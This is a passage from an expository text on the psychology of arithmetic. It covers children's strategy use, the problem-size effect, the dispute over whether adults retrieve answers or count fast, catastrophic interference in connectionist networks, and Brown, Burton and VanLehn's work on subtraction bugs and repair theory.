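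Reeve and colleagues also complain that microgenetic researchers have done little to explain what it means when children follow different routes. They timed 164 children on 12 single-digit sums on four occasions over several years. One group's times were fairly short and became less variable, a second group started slow and variable but settled down, and a third stayed slow and variable. The groups differed in how quickly they could name the number of dots in sets of one to three, but not in memory span or non-verbal intelligence. The study used times as a stand-in for strategies, so it cannot show which strategies each group used.

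The number of waves also depends on how finely researchers divide up strategies. Siegler and Jenkins counted a shortcut sum that starts with the larger number as an ordinary shortcut sum, while Jones and VanLehn treated it as a separate strategy. For comparing fractions, many psychologists had recognised only two approaches, but Faulkenberry and Pierce found five strategies, and Fazio and colleagues found 19 with a wider range of problems. Depending on the scheme, the count could range from one strategy per person to almost one per trial.

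Fazio's two coders agreed on 90% of the trials they both coded, but coders could agree on distinctions that make no difference to how people think. A difference in speed or accuracy between strategies, such as the one for the min strategy in Siegler's 1987 data, is better evidence for a distinction. By this standard, there are good grounds for separating tracing from labelling in the gear study, but accuracy alone doesn't support separating the study's two most advanced strategies.

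Some children also seem to use very few strategies. In the gear study, 41 children used tracing at least once, 38 used labelling, 16 skipped gears and 6 used the odd-even rule, an average of about 1.5 of these strategies per child. The true figure may be higher, because the children explained themselves only after every third problem and the count leaves out guessing. Still, the evidence that one person uses many strategies is much stronger for addition and fractions than for gears. A child who has found only one workable method for a task may keep using it.

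## Remembering an answer or working it out

Adults take longer to solve 4 + 3 than 2 + 1, although they have known both answers since childhood. This is an example of the *problem-size effect*, the rise in solution time and errors as the numbers in a problem get larger. The effect shrinks with age. In Groen and Parkman's study, solution time rose by about 410 milliseconds per unit of the smaller number in first graders and by about 20 milliseconds in adults.

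Counting at 20 ms a step would mean getting through 50 numbers a second, which seems too fast for silent counting. Groen and Parkman therefore concluded that adults usually retrieve the answers, and that the small slope remains because retrieval fails on about 5% of trials and people then count. This would explain the 20 ms slope if adults count as slowly as first graders, at 410 ms a step, since 5% of 410 ms is about 20 ms. But *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about 125 ms per number for silent counting. At that speed, adults would have to count on 16% of trials to produce the same slope.

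Adults take longer to answer 4 + 3 than 2 + 1. Most psychologists accepted that adults retrieve the answers to small sums from memory, but it is not obvious why one answer should take longer to retrieve than the other.

### Why larger sums might take longer

People may get less practice with larger sums. Hamann and Ashcraft found that larger sums appear less often in elementary school textbooks. Siegler and Shrager added that children make more counting errors on larger sums, so the larger sums become linked to more wrong answers, which compete with the right one. Barrouillet and Thevenot doubt that frequency can matter so much. Readers recognise a word that occurs 3,000 times per million words only about 15 ms faster than one that occurs 60 times, whereas adults took over 90 ms longer for 2 + 4 than for 2 + 1. The comparison is loose because recognising a word differs from recalling an answer.

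Similar facts may also interfere with each other in memory, as some network models of arithmetic assume. Zbrodoff tested this idea with letter sums such as A + 3 = D. Some sets of problems overlapped (M + 2, M + 3, M + 4) and others did not (A + 2, D + 3, H + 4). A problem-size effect appeared when the problems overlapped and people practiced them unequally.

Or adults may use slower procedures on some trials, as Groen and Parkman thought. LeFevre and colleagues asked adults how they had solved each sum. Excluding ties, they reported retrieval on over 80% of sums up to 10 but only 47% of larger ones. Averaging times over such a mixture would produce a problem-size effect. But times also rose with problem size on trials where people reported retrieval, so the mixture is not the whole explanation unless some reports were wrong.

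The remaining possibility is that adults count so fast that they don't notice. Ashcraft and Battaglia's 1978 evidence against counting was limited. They found that response times rose with the square of the sum instead of in a straight line, but they tested only 12 people. Barrouillet and Thevenot also point out that the sum and its square correlated at 0.966 across the problems, so it was hard to tell a curve from a line.

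Different people may also show the effect for different reasons. In *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries*, Prado, Lu and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 27 Chinese and 26 American adults as they checked multiplications. Larger problems raised activity more in speech-sound regions in the Chinese group, and more in a region associated with calculation in the American group. The researchers suggest that the Chinese adults find larger products harder to recall, while the Americans calculate them more often. This evidence is indirect because a brain region can take part in several processes.

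### A race between memory and procedure

Logan's *instance theory* of 1988 explains how people could move from calculating to remembering without choosing to. Each time a person solves a problem, they store a separate memory of the problem and its answer. When the problem comes up again, the calculation and the retrieval of every stored memory start at once, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. Practice adds more memories, so the fastest retrieval tends to finish sooner. Logan assumed that the calculation itself does not speed up, but Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016) question this in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*.

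An invented example shows how much time this saves. Suppose counting always takes 2 seconds and retrieving a single memory takes 4 seconds on average, with exponentially distributed times. The fastest of n memories then takes 4/n seconds on average. Retrieval finishes before counting with probability 1 − e<sup>−n/2</sup>, and the average time to an answer is (4/n)(1 − e<sup>−n/2</sup>) seconds.

| Stored memories | Trials on which memory wins | Average time in seconds |
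|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 39% | 1.57 |
| 2 | 63% | 1.26 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.86 |
| 8 | 98% | 0.49 |
| 16 | over 99% | 0.25 |

The first memory saves 0.43 seconds, while the last eight together save only 0.24. Once remembering is nearly always faster than working the answer out, doubling the number of memories halves the average time. More generally, if retrieval times follow a Weibull distribution with shape c (the exponential is the case c = 1), the fastest of n memories takes, on average, n<sup>−1/c</sup> times as long as a single memory. This is a power law of practice, and Logan predicted that both the average time and the spread of times would follow it. In this theory, each person's times follow the law, not just the group's average.

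A race doesn't quite fit the definition of a strategy mixture, because several processes work on the same problem at once. It isn't a heuristic ensemble either, because only the process that finishes first contributes to the answer.

### Counting too fast to notice

Fayol and Thevenot revived the idea of fast counting in 2012 with an experiment on Swiss engineering students. On some trials, the sign (+, − or ×) appeared 150 ms before the numbers. Seeing the sign early made addition and subtraction 40 to 60 ms faster but did not help with multiplication. A plus sign alone cannot bring a particular answer to mind, so they concluded that it prompts people to prepare a general procedure, and that people retrieve multiplication answers from memory.

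In a second experiment, an early plus sign gave no significant advantage for ties such as 3 + 3. Fayol and Thevenot took this as evidence that people retrieve those answers too. In *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, a review of the dispute, Chen and Campbell (2017) note that ties were still 29 ms faster with the early sign, the same as the average gain for other types of addition. When they ran a similar experiment with 144 Chinese and Canadian adults, the early sign helped with addition, multiplication and ties. An early sign therefore seems to help even on problems that people probably solve from memory.

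Barrouillet and Thevenot looked for signs of counting in solution times. They reanalysed data from 91 French students who had solved 16 addition problems, made from the numbers 1 to 4, six times each. Excluding ties such as 2 + 2, times rose by about 20 ms for each unit of the sum. For 15 students, times hardly changed with the size of either number. These students were also the fastest, averaging 629 ms, against 761 ms for the 44 students whose times rose with both numbers. Barrouillet and Thevenot suggested that the fast group retrieved the answers and that most of the others moved rapidly along the number sequence. But the students had not reported their strategies, and some might have sometimes counted consciously.

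Uittenhove and colleagues therefore collected strategy reports and used a wider range of problems. They gave 90 students in Geneva all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, six times each. A week later, the students solved the sums once more and said how they had reached each answer. The main analysis covered 51 "frequent retrievers", who reported retrieving all the non-tie answers with numbers up to 4 and at least 90% of all answers up to 10. Their times rose at very different rates for different kinds of sum:

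| Kind of sum | Example | Extra time per unit of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Ties up to 5 + 5 | 4 + 4 | 8 ms |
| Both numbers from 1 to 4, without ties | 4 + 3 | 47 ms |
| 1 and a number from 5 to 9 | 7 + 1 | 7 ms |
| Other sums up to 10 with a number above 4 | 6 + 3 | −5 ms (no reliable effect) |

The slope was steepest for the smallest sums, which people have practised most. If larger sums were slower only because people practise them less, the slope should not be steepest for the smallest ones.

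Uittenhove and colleagues propose that adults solve these sums by counting at about 45 ms per step. For 3 + 2, a person holds the 3 in mind as three items and matches them to "1, 2, 3" in the number sequence. They then hold the 2 as two items and match them to "4, 5", so the answer is 5. This works only for numbers up to 4, because people can attend to only about four items at once. They are aware of the answer but not the steps, so they report remembering it.

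### Whether there is a boundary at 4

Chen and Campbell find it odd that adults would automate counting from one, when children usually replace it with the min strategy. They also point out that 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both need five steps in this theory, yet the frequent retrievers were 48 ms faster at adding 1 and 4 than 2 and 3. The min strategy would explain the difference, since it takes one step for 1 + 4 and two for 2 + 3. But the difference is missing from the earlier French data, where 1 + 4 and 4 + 1 averaged 720 ms and 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 averaged 711 ms. Chen and Campbell acknowledge that their preferred model, a memory network with interference, also did not reproduce the general advantage for sums with a 1.

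Some of the "retrieved" answers may have come from slower, conscious counting. People reported their strategies after six rounds of practice, and those who had counted at first might have remembered the answers by then. Chen and Campbell note that the frequent retrievers averaged 821 ms on the smallest non-tie sums, compared with 729 ms in a Canadian sample. Still, conscious counting probably doesn't explain the whole slope. Over all the sums, the frequent retrievers took about half a second longer when they reported working an answer out. For that difference to produce a slope of 47 ms, worked-out answers would have to become about nine percentage points more common with each unit of the sum. That would make them almost 40 points more common for 3 + 4 than for 1 + 2, although these people later reported retrieving both.

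The boundary depends on which sums researchers include. When Chen and Campbell left out sums with a 1, times rose steadily from sums of 5 to sums of 8, well past the supposed limit, and dropped only at 9 and 10. They argue that people are unusually familiar with the pairs that make 10, and that sums to 9 may benefit from being close to 10.

Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, object that the difference in slopes disappears only if one ignores sums to 9 and 10. In their data, sums to 10 were no faster than sums to 9, and sums to 11 were much slower, although they are also close to 10. The comparison with 11 is weak, because the students reported retrieving only 24% of non-tie answers above 10. Their better reply is that Chen and Campbell's network predicts a size effect for every kind of small sum, but the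 slope was close to zero for non-tie sums up to 10 that include a number above 4 and no 1, even without the pairs that make 10.

### Evidence from brain scans and children

Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues tried to settle the question by scanning 128 children and adults, with the children aged 8–9, 11–12 or 14–15. Many 8- and 9-year-olds still count, so the researchers first found brain regions where activity in this group increased with the size of the sum. They expected the same regions to respond to the size of the smallest sums in adults if adults count those sums too.

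When they left out ties and sums to 10, the supposed boundary disappeared from the solution times. When adults answered aloud, times rose by 59 ms per unit for sums with numbers up to 4 and by 67 ms for sums with a larger number, as Chen and Campbell would expect. But in people over 10, activity in the three regions increased reliably with the size of the sum only when both numbers were 4 or less. This response also grew stronger with age in one of the regions, the intraparietal sulcus, a fold of the brain important for numbers.

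The researchers conclude that people gradually automate counting for very small sums. Their evidence favours that view, but not decisively. Among adults alone, the difference between smaller and larger sums was statistically significant in only one of the three regions. It is also unclear why activity did not increase for the larger sums when solution times did. The researchers speculate that people use more varied strategies on these sums, which would make a consistent increase harder to detect.

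Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, used the solution times of 61 first and sixth graders to reach the opposite conclusion. Ties showed a size effect in the first grade but not in the sixth, which suggests that children move from counting to retrieval. Other sums showed the effect in both grades. Andras and Macizo argue that this contradicts the fast-counting theory, which proposes different mechanisms for the smallest non-tie sums and for slightly larger ones. Their result fits retrieval with interference. But similar slopes do not prove a shared mechanism, since the brain-scan study found similar slopes with different patterns of activity. Some sixth graders may also have counted deliberately on the larger sums.

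### Tests that could separate counting from retrieval

Response times alone may not distinguish a fast procedure from a lookup, a problem Suppes and Groen had already noticed with children's times. For the 12 smallest non-tie sums in the Geneva study, times correlated at 0.945 with the number of counting steps and at 0.964 with the retrieval times of Chen and Campbell's network. To find out whether a language model has memorised an answer or computes it, researchers might try to delete the memory and see whether the model still gives the answer. They cannot do this with a person's memory of a sum, so they need other evidence.

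One test is whether practice on some problems speeds up others. Practising a procedure should help with every problem that uses it, whereas remembering 4 + 3 should not help with 3 + 2. In experiments by Campbell and Beech, practising some sums with a zero sped up other sums with a zero, which suggests a general rule. Practice with other sums did not transfer, even between sums with a 1, where counting takes only one step. Practice does transfer between letter sums, so the test can detect counting.

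The absence of transfer is the best behavioural evidence for retrieval, but transfer may also be absent when people calculate. Chen and Campbell acknowledge that nobody has found transfer for sums above 10, although Canadian adults typically report calculating on 25% to 50% of those trials. They suggest that people's methods vary too much for transfer to show. People might also count the first time and remember the answer the next time, in which case practice would help only with the same problem.

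Researchers also test for interference between particular facts. When Canadian adults practise 2 × 3, they become slower at 2 + 3, presumably because recalling one answer suppresses the other. Practising rules such as n × 0 = 0 does not slow the corresponding additions. Chinese adults showed this interference for ties (such as 3 + 3) but not for other small sums, so they may use a fast procedure for those other sums where Canadians use memory. Chen and Campbell caution that Chinese children learn multiplication facts in a preferred order, which could also weaken the link between 2 × 3 and 2 + 3.

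Ties such as 4 + 4 are useful for checking these tests. Both sides accept that adults retrieve ties, so a reliable sign of counting should not appear on them. Counting would take eight steps for 4 + 4 and seven for 3 + 4, but the French students averaged 642 ms for 4 + 4 and 752 ms for 3 + 4. The benefit of showing the plus sign early fails this check because it also appears on ties. Chen and Campbell found the same benefit on sums that contain a 1, but practice did not transfer for those sums, so the two tests conflict on them.

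Researchers can also track people while they are answering. Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017), in *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, asked 30 adults to point to each answer on a number line and recorded the finger's path. The finger first headed for the larger number and then veered towards the answer. Paths for neighbouring sums, such as 5 + 2 and 5 + 3, separated about 52 ms later for each extra unit in the smaller number. This suggests that people start from the larger number and move step by step, as in the min strategy. Uittenhove and colleagues instead propose that people count through both numbers. However, pointing at a number line might encourage people to move along one in their heads, even if they would normally remember the answer.

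## Networks that learn arithmetic facts and forget them

Both sides of the dispute over fast counting accept that adults remember some answers, such as 4 + 4 = 8. Adults might store each fact separately. *Connectionists*, who model the mind with small neural networks, propose instead that one set of connections holds all the facts. Such networks make many of the same mistakes as people, but they can lose a whole set of facts after a little new training, which people rarely do.

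### Many facts in the same weights

A network for arithmetic has input units for the two numbers in a problem and output units for the answer. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects another. If the inputs connect directly to the outputs, an output unit's value is

o = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + …

where x<sub>i</sub> is the activation of input i and w<sub>i</sub> is the weight of its connection. In training, a computer presents a problem, compares each output with its target value t, and corrects the weights:

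change in w<sub>i</sub> = η(t − o)x<sub>i</sub>

where η sets the size of the correction. Most models also have a layer of *hidden units* between inputs and outputs. They use *backpropagation*, a method that works out how much each weight contributed to the error.

In *Dynamics of Arithmetic*, Dallaway (1994) stored the 64 multiplication facts from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 in a network with ten hidden units and about 500 connections. Every problem passes through the same ten hidden units, so none is reserved for a single problem such as 7 × 8.

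The coding of the numbers determines which problems are similar for the network. In Dallaway's network, a 6 fully activates the input unit for 6 and half activates the units for 5 and 7. Similar problems interfere because they use many of the same weights. In a network without hidden units, training on one problem changes the output for another by

η(t − o)(x<sub>1</sub>y<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>y<sub>2</sub> + …)

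where y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub> and so on are the other problem's inputs. The sum in the second pair of brackets measures how much the two problems overlap.

In an invented example, each number switches on three neighbouring input units, and the numbers 1 and 2 have two of these units in common. The problems 3 + 1 and 3 + 2 then each use six inputs and share five of them. All weights start at zero, and η is 1/6, so that one presentation corrects an output completely. The network trains once on 3 + 1 and then once on 3 + 2. Its answer is the output with the higher value:

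| Problem | When tested | Output for "4" | Output for "5" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 1 | After training on 3 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4 |
| 3 + 2 | After training on 3 + 1 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 4 |
| 3 + 2 | After training on 3 + 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 3 + 1 | After training on 3 + 2 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 5 |

A single presentation of 3 + 2 is enough to make the network get 3 + 1 wrong. If the two problems had the same answer, the overlap between them would have been useful, because a network trained on only one would have got the other right too.

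### Losing the ones facts

McCloskey and Cohen reported this kind of loss in 1989. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, they first trained a backpropagation network on the 17 sums that contain a 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. When it had learned them thoroughly, they trained it on the 17 sums that contain a 2 and kept testing it on the ones:

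| Learning trials on the twos | Ones facts still correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| Up to 5 | 20% |
| 5 more | 1% |
| 15 in all | 0% |

The sums 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 are in both sets, so the zero presumably refers to the other 15.

Psychologists call this *catastrophic interference*. The sums 4 + 1 and 4 + 2 share an input but need different answers, so each correction for 4 + 2 also disturbs the answer to 4 + 1. Some settings of the weights give the right answer to both, but training on the twos alone doesn't steer the network towards them. French adds that even a small change in the weights can sometimes wipe out earlier learning.

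Some interference is normal in people too. Barnes and Underwood had people learn to answer nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. According to *APECS*, a paper on a later memory model, people still recalled about 50% of the first list once they had almost mastered the second. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it again forgot catastrophically.

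Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another and then had to recognise them, so the problem is not limited to arithmetic. With more study, the networks' ability to tell old items from new ones also either declined or went up and down, when it should have improved.

The early tests may exaggerate the damage. An item counted as forgotten if any output unit was too far from its target, even if most of the old learning was still in the weights. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured relearning time instead and found that a network often needed very little retraining to recover the old items. But French notes that later work also found deeper losses.

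### Keeping old facts

The simplest remedy is to mix old and new problems. If the network in the invented example alternates between 3 + 1 and 3 + 2, it answers both correctly from the fifth presentation on. The remaining error then shrinks by a sixth with each further presentation.

A learner who no longer meets the old problems could *replay* them from memory. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, propose that the brain does something like this. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores a new experience and then repeatedly reactivates it in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Each reactivation changes the connections there only a little, so the new memory mixes with others. The neocortex can then learn what many experiences have in common without losing what it already holds.

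Studies of amnesia support the idea of two systems. People with damage to the hippocampus and nearby structures tend to lose recent memories but keep very old ones. In two experiments, rats did no better than chance if the damage came within a day of learning, but much better if it came later. This suggests that memories gradually come to depend less on the hippocampus. McClelland and colleagues infer mainly from how networks behave that the purpose of this process is to prevent interference, and the amnesia studies do not show that.

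French describes a more direct parallel in rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then 8 seconds, then 40 seconds again. They learned the 40-second delay no faster the second time, as if they had completely forgotten it. Rats that had first learned both delays together could later switch between them quickly.

Another remedy is to reduce the overlap. If every problem had its own input unit, 3 + 1 and 3 + 2 would not interfere, but practice on one problem could not help with any other. French's less extreme method strengthens the most active hidden units for each item and weakens the rest, so that different items share fewer units. This reduces forgetting if there aren't too many items, but such networks generalise less well to new ones.

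Networks also forget less if they have already learned the regularities of a subject, because new items then resemble what they already represent. In a later paper, McClelland links catastrophic interference to rapidly learning information that conflicts with earlier knowledge.

### Children do not learn in sealed blocks

McCloskey and Cohen trained their network on the ones until it had learned them, and then only on the twos. This makes the experiment a poor model of school arithmetic, because a child learning 4 + 2 still comes across 4 + 1 and can count to find the answer if she has forgotten it.

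In 1992, McCloskey and Lindemann used a more lifelike training schedule for MATHNET, a network that models how adults recall multiplication facts. As Dallaway describes it, MATHNET first practised the two times table, then the twos and threes together, and so on, with new problems appearing twice as often as old ones. A second phase covered all 64 problems. They trained three networks and tested each problem ten times. Two networks made no mistakes and the third made one.

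So a network can learn arithmetic facts in stages if the old ones keep coming up. The more general difficulty remains, because people can remember things for a long time without encountering them again. French points out that people do forget unrepeated items, but gradually.

Much larger networks have the same weakness. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) concludes that deep networks almost completely lack the human ability to keep learning without losing old skills. This conclusion is about deep networks in general and does not measure how much current language models forget. But language models also store what they learn in shared weights, so further training on a narrow set of texts could damage their other abilities. The damage would probably be greater the more the new material conflicts with the old, and smaller if developers mix in old material.

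### The same mistakes as people

Interference between similar facts may also explain why adults make particular mistakes. In 1985, Campbell and Graham tested 60 adults on multiplication under mild time pressure. They got 7.65% of answers wrong, and most of the errors were correct answers to a problem with one number in common. For example, people often say that 6 × 7 is 48, which is the answer to 6 × 8. Networks make similar errors:

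| Type of wrong answer | Adults | MATHNET | Dallaway's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for a problem that shares a number | 79% | 79% | 87% |
| Right for another problem in the table | 14% | 5% | 13% |
| Not in the table | 7% | 16% | 0% |

Dallaway's network cannot produce the last kind of error, because it has output units only for real products. MATHNET has separate output units for the tens and ones digits and often combines digits from different answers.

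In MATHNET, each number activates three neighbouring input units, as in the invented example. The units then influence one another until they settle into a stable pattern, and the settling time represents the response time. McCloskey and Lindemann simulated time pressure by skipping the first five of the 16 settling steps, and the networks then got 2.7% of answers wrong. The networks also took longer to answer larger problems. This problem-size effect came mainly from the training frequencies, because the smallest problems appeared seven times in each round of the second phase. Changing only the order in which the networks met the problems did not produce the effect.

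People answer ties such as 7 × 7 quickly, but MATHNET showed no advantage for them. Ties were also among the slowest problems for Dallaway's network until he added an input unit that comes on only for ties, which he admits is an ad hoc solution. He initially trained his networks more often on smaller problems, and their response times correlated at 0.36 with adults' times. The correlation fell to 0.19 after long further training in which all problems appeared equally often.

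Campbell's *network-interference model* instead builds the problem-size effect into its number scale. Butterworth, Zorzi and colleagues (2001), in *Storage and retrieval of addition facts*, describe a 1995 simulation of it for sums with the digits 2 to 9. A problem activates many possible answers, each according to how similar it is to the problem, while the total activation inhibits every answer. The model produces the first answer to reach a threshold. Large numbers lie closer together on the model's scale than small ones, so large problems activate more competing answers and take longer. Ties are faster because Campbell made them 5% less similar to other problems than their features implied. These assumptions are enough to produce the effects, but the model does not explain where they come from.

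Verguts and Fias proposed the *interacting-neighbours model* in 2005. It represents the tens and units digits of possible answers separately, and answers to neighbouring problems support each other where their digits agree and compete where they differ. For example, the nearest neighbours of 4 × 6 = 24 have the answers 18, 20, 28 and 30, two of which share its tens digit. The nearest neighbours of 7 × 8 = 56 have the answers 48, 49, 63 and 64, none of which shares its tens digit. In the model, these interactions favour small problems, ties and problems with a 5. Domahs, Domahs and colleagues (2007) found that agreement between digits also affects people, which supports the separate coding of tens and units. But both that coding and the arrangement of problems as neighbours are assumptions of the model.

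### What one training history can explain

MATHNET can produce 48 for 6 × 7, although nobody gave it a rule for that error. Its 64 facts and its pattern of errors all follow from one way of coding numbers, one learning rule and one practice schedule. This explanation is much shorter than a list of errors, and researchers can test it by changing the schedule.

Dallaway's network also leads to a prediction that nobody built into it. For 3 × 8, the output unit for 27 becomes active first, and the unit for 24 then overtakes it. If time pressure makes people accept an answer too early, their wrong answers should come faster than their right ones.

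Dallaway found one hidden unit that responds strongly to problems with a 5 or a 9, and another that responds to the two and three times tables. These units are somewhat like partial rules, and each contributes to many answers. The training history and the coding of the numbers can at least partly explain why the units developed, which a description of all ten hidden units would not.

A single associative network may still not explain all of human multiplication. Dallaway describes JG, a person with brain damage who practised 0 × 8 and 0 × 9 and then got 139 of 140 other zero problems right. Practising 2 × 7 helped JG with 7 × 2, but JG solved only 5 of 355 unpractised problems without a zero. People may therefore have both a general rule for zero and a network of separate facts, and in 1994 Dallaway knew of no model that combined the two.

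## Systematic errors in subtraction and the rules behind them

A pupil can know every subtraction fact and still answer 50 − 23 with 33. Perhaps she is carrying out the wrong procedure perfectly, always taking the smaller digit in a column from the larger one, so in the ones column she works out 3 − 0. In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton developed a way of diagnosing errors from the idea that pupils can follow faulty procedures correctly. They borrowed the word *bug* from computer programming for a small, stable fault in a procedure that produces the same kind of wrong answer each time it applies.

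*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of a school year that his errors were random. He answered 923 + 481 with 114. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 that he should have carried and dropped the other digit. He made the same error in multiplication. In a word problem, he correctly chose to add 2975 and 1828 but got 3191. The teacher saw only the answer and assumed he had trouble with word problems as well.

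Another pupil answered 328 + 917 with 1345. He carried a 1 from the ones column and added it to both the tens and the hundreds. Brown and colleagues point out that a child who keeps track of the carried 1 on a finger could easily do this by forgetting to bend the finger back. They concluded that pupils are very good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones.

### Diagnosing a bug

Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, represent a skill as a *procedural network*, which divides it into sub-skills. For subtraction, these include deciding whether to borrow, taking one from the next column, adding ten to the current column, and finding the difference between two digits. In their program BUGGY, a bug is a faulty version of one of these parts. The program can swap in the faulty part without changing the rest of the network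 and work out every digit that a pupil with that bug would write.

One wrong answer is rarely enough for a diagnosis. The answer 33 for 50 − 23 could also come from a pupil who borrows correctly in general but believes that 0 minus any number N is N. Other problems separate the two bugs:

| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller digit from larger | 0 − N = N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 − 23 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
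| 52 − 28 | 24 | 36 | 24 |
| 520 − 238 | 282 | 318 | 298 |

A pupil who answers 33 and then 24 probably has the second bug. The last problem separates all three procedures by itself, because one column has a zero on top and another requires borrowing for a different reason. A program can choose test items this way by simulating the remaining candidates and looking for problems on which they disagree.

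Pupils can also have several bugs at once. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, describes a pupil who answered 7002 − 239 with 4873. The pupil had to borrow for three columns, and each time skipped the zeros and took one from the 7, which ended up as 4. The same pupil answered 34 − 14 with 24, writing 4 for 4 − 4. Skipping zeros when borrowing cannot explain that answer, so VanLehn diagnosed two bugs.

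A catalogue of 89 bugs would allow 3,916 pairs and 113,564 sets of three. Burton's program DEBUGGY narrows the search by starting with bugs that reproduce at least one of the pupil's wrong answers and combining those. It has to simulate each combination, because one bug can hide another. For example, a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger never borrows, so nobody can see whether she would borrow correctly.

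The program also has to allow for *slips*, such as writing 5 for 7 − 3, which pupils occasionally make whatever procedure they use. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, added a new bug to their catalogue only if it could generate the answers to an entire test. This standard is strict because a made-up rule that fits one wrong answer will usually fail on the others.

### How many errors the catalogue explains

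Brown and Burton tried their system on 20,000 test items from 1,300 pupils. Researchers later used DEBUGGY to analyse the work of several thousand pupils. Brown and VanLehn counted 89 observed subtraction bugs in 1980 and VanLehn reported 76 in 1983, so the number probably depends on what researchers count as a separate bug. Similar studies found 68 bugs in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers.

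According to Brown and VanLehn, the catalogue accounted for "a substantial number" of pupils' errors, and discoveries of new bugs were becoming rare. They do not give a percentage, and some pupils were not diagnosed because they did not follow any one bug consistently through a test. The catalogue therefore shows that many errors are systematic, but not that most pupils with wrong answers have a bug.

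Someone also has to write each bug into such a catalogue by hand. *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (2018) describes an attempt to avoid this, in which a program infers the faulty procedures from the answers of about 300 pupils.

### How one gap can produce many bugs

Even a complete catalogue would not explain why pupils have these bugs and not others. In another paper, Brown and VanLehn describe their catalogue as an "extensional, ad hoc theory", meaning that it explains errors from a list of bugs specified in advance. With *repair theory*, they try to replace the list with a *generator*, a small set of mechanisms that can produce many strategies or errors.

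In repair theory, a pupil starts with an incomplete procedure, perhaps because she has forgotten a step or not yet learned it. On some problems she reaches an impasse, because the procedure requires something she cannot do. She then makes a simple *repair* that lets her continue, whereas a computer program might stop.

Suppose a pupil can borrow from ordinary digits but has not learned what to do when the next digit is 0. In 304 − 106 she needs to borrow for the ones column, and her procedure tells her to take one from the 0. The correct answer is 198. Different repairs give different wrong answers:

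| Repair | What the pupil does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the step | Turns the 4 into 14 but takes nothing from another column | 208 |
| Do the step further left | Takes one from the 3 and leaves the 0 alone | 108 |
| Use a similar step from addition | Adds one to the 0 | 218 |
| Go back and swap the digits | Gives up on borrowing and works out 6 − 4 | 202 |
| Go back and count | Reasons that 4 things minus 6 leaves none | 200 |

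Researchers have observed all five of these bugs. None of the repairs is specific to borrowing from zero. For example, a pupil who has not learned to borrow at all could swap the digits in every column where the top digit is smaller, and would then have the bug that gives 33 for 50 − 23.

Brown and VanLehn generated incomplete procedures by writing correct subtraction as 12 rules and deleting them one at a time. They did not delete a general rule if a special case of it remained, since this would produce pupils who can borrow from a zero but not from a 7. They also assumed that pupils reject repairs whose results look obviously wrong, such as an answer with a gap in the middle.

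A central assumption of the theory is that any repair can follow any impasse unless the pupil rejects it. This makes the theory hard to adjust, because a repair added to explain one bug also applies to every other impasse and may predict bugs that nobody has seen.

### What repair theory gets right and wrong

The theory has to generate bugs that pupils have and avoid those that they would never have. Brown and VanLehn asked experienced diagnosticians to judge which procedures were too absurd to occur. They also tried an extension in which the pupil stops and makes a repair at certain points even though she could carry on, for example whenever the top digit is 0:

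| | Repair theory | With the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Observed bugs generated | 21 | 43 |
| Observed bugs missed, out of 89 | 68 | 46 |
| Correct procedures generated | 1 | 10 |
| Other procedures generated | 11 | about 127 |
| All procedures generated | 33 | about 180 |

Of the 11 other procedures in the basic theory, ten were plausible but unobserved. The eleventh was absurd, since a pupil following it would borrow correctly, even across zeros, but answer only the ones column.

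The best evidence for the theory is that it predicted bugs before researchers observed them, which a catalogue cannot do. In September 1979, only 16 of its 33 procedures were known bugs. By December, researchers had observed 21 of them.

But the theory missed about three quarters of the known bugs, including 0 − N = N. A pupil with this bug can borrow in other columns, so nothing in her procedure should stop her from borrowing when the top digit is 0. Brown and VanLehn suggest that she has discovered that she cannot take one *from* a zero and wrongly concludes that she cannot borrow *for* a zero either. If so, the bug should often accompany bugs about borrowing from a zero. It seemed to in their limited data, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the pattern.

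The extension generates twice as many observed bugs, but it also generates many more that nobody has observed. It depends on nine stopping conditions that Brown and VanLehn chose to fit the data. They therefore left it out of the theory, which seems right, because nine hand-picked conditions are not much better than a longer list of bugs.

Even the basic theory is not obviously shorter than a list of the bugs. To generate 21 known bugs, it needs the rules of correct subtraction, about ten repairs and several reasons for rejecting repairs. Its designers also compared many ways of dividing up subtraction and chose the one that fitted best. The theory would shorten the description much more if the same repairs explained errors in other subjects. Brown and VanLehn designed the repairs to apply to other subjects, but in 1980 they had tested the theory only on subtraction.

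### Bugs that change from one day to the next

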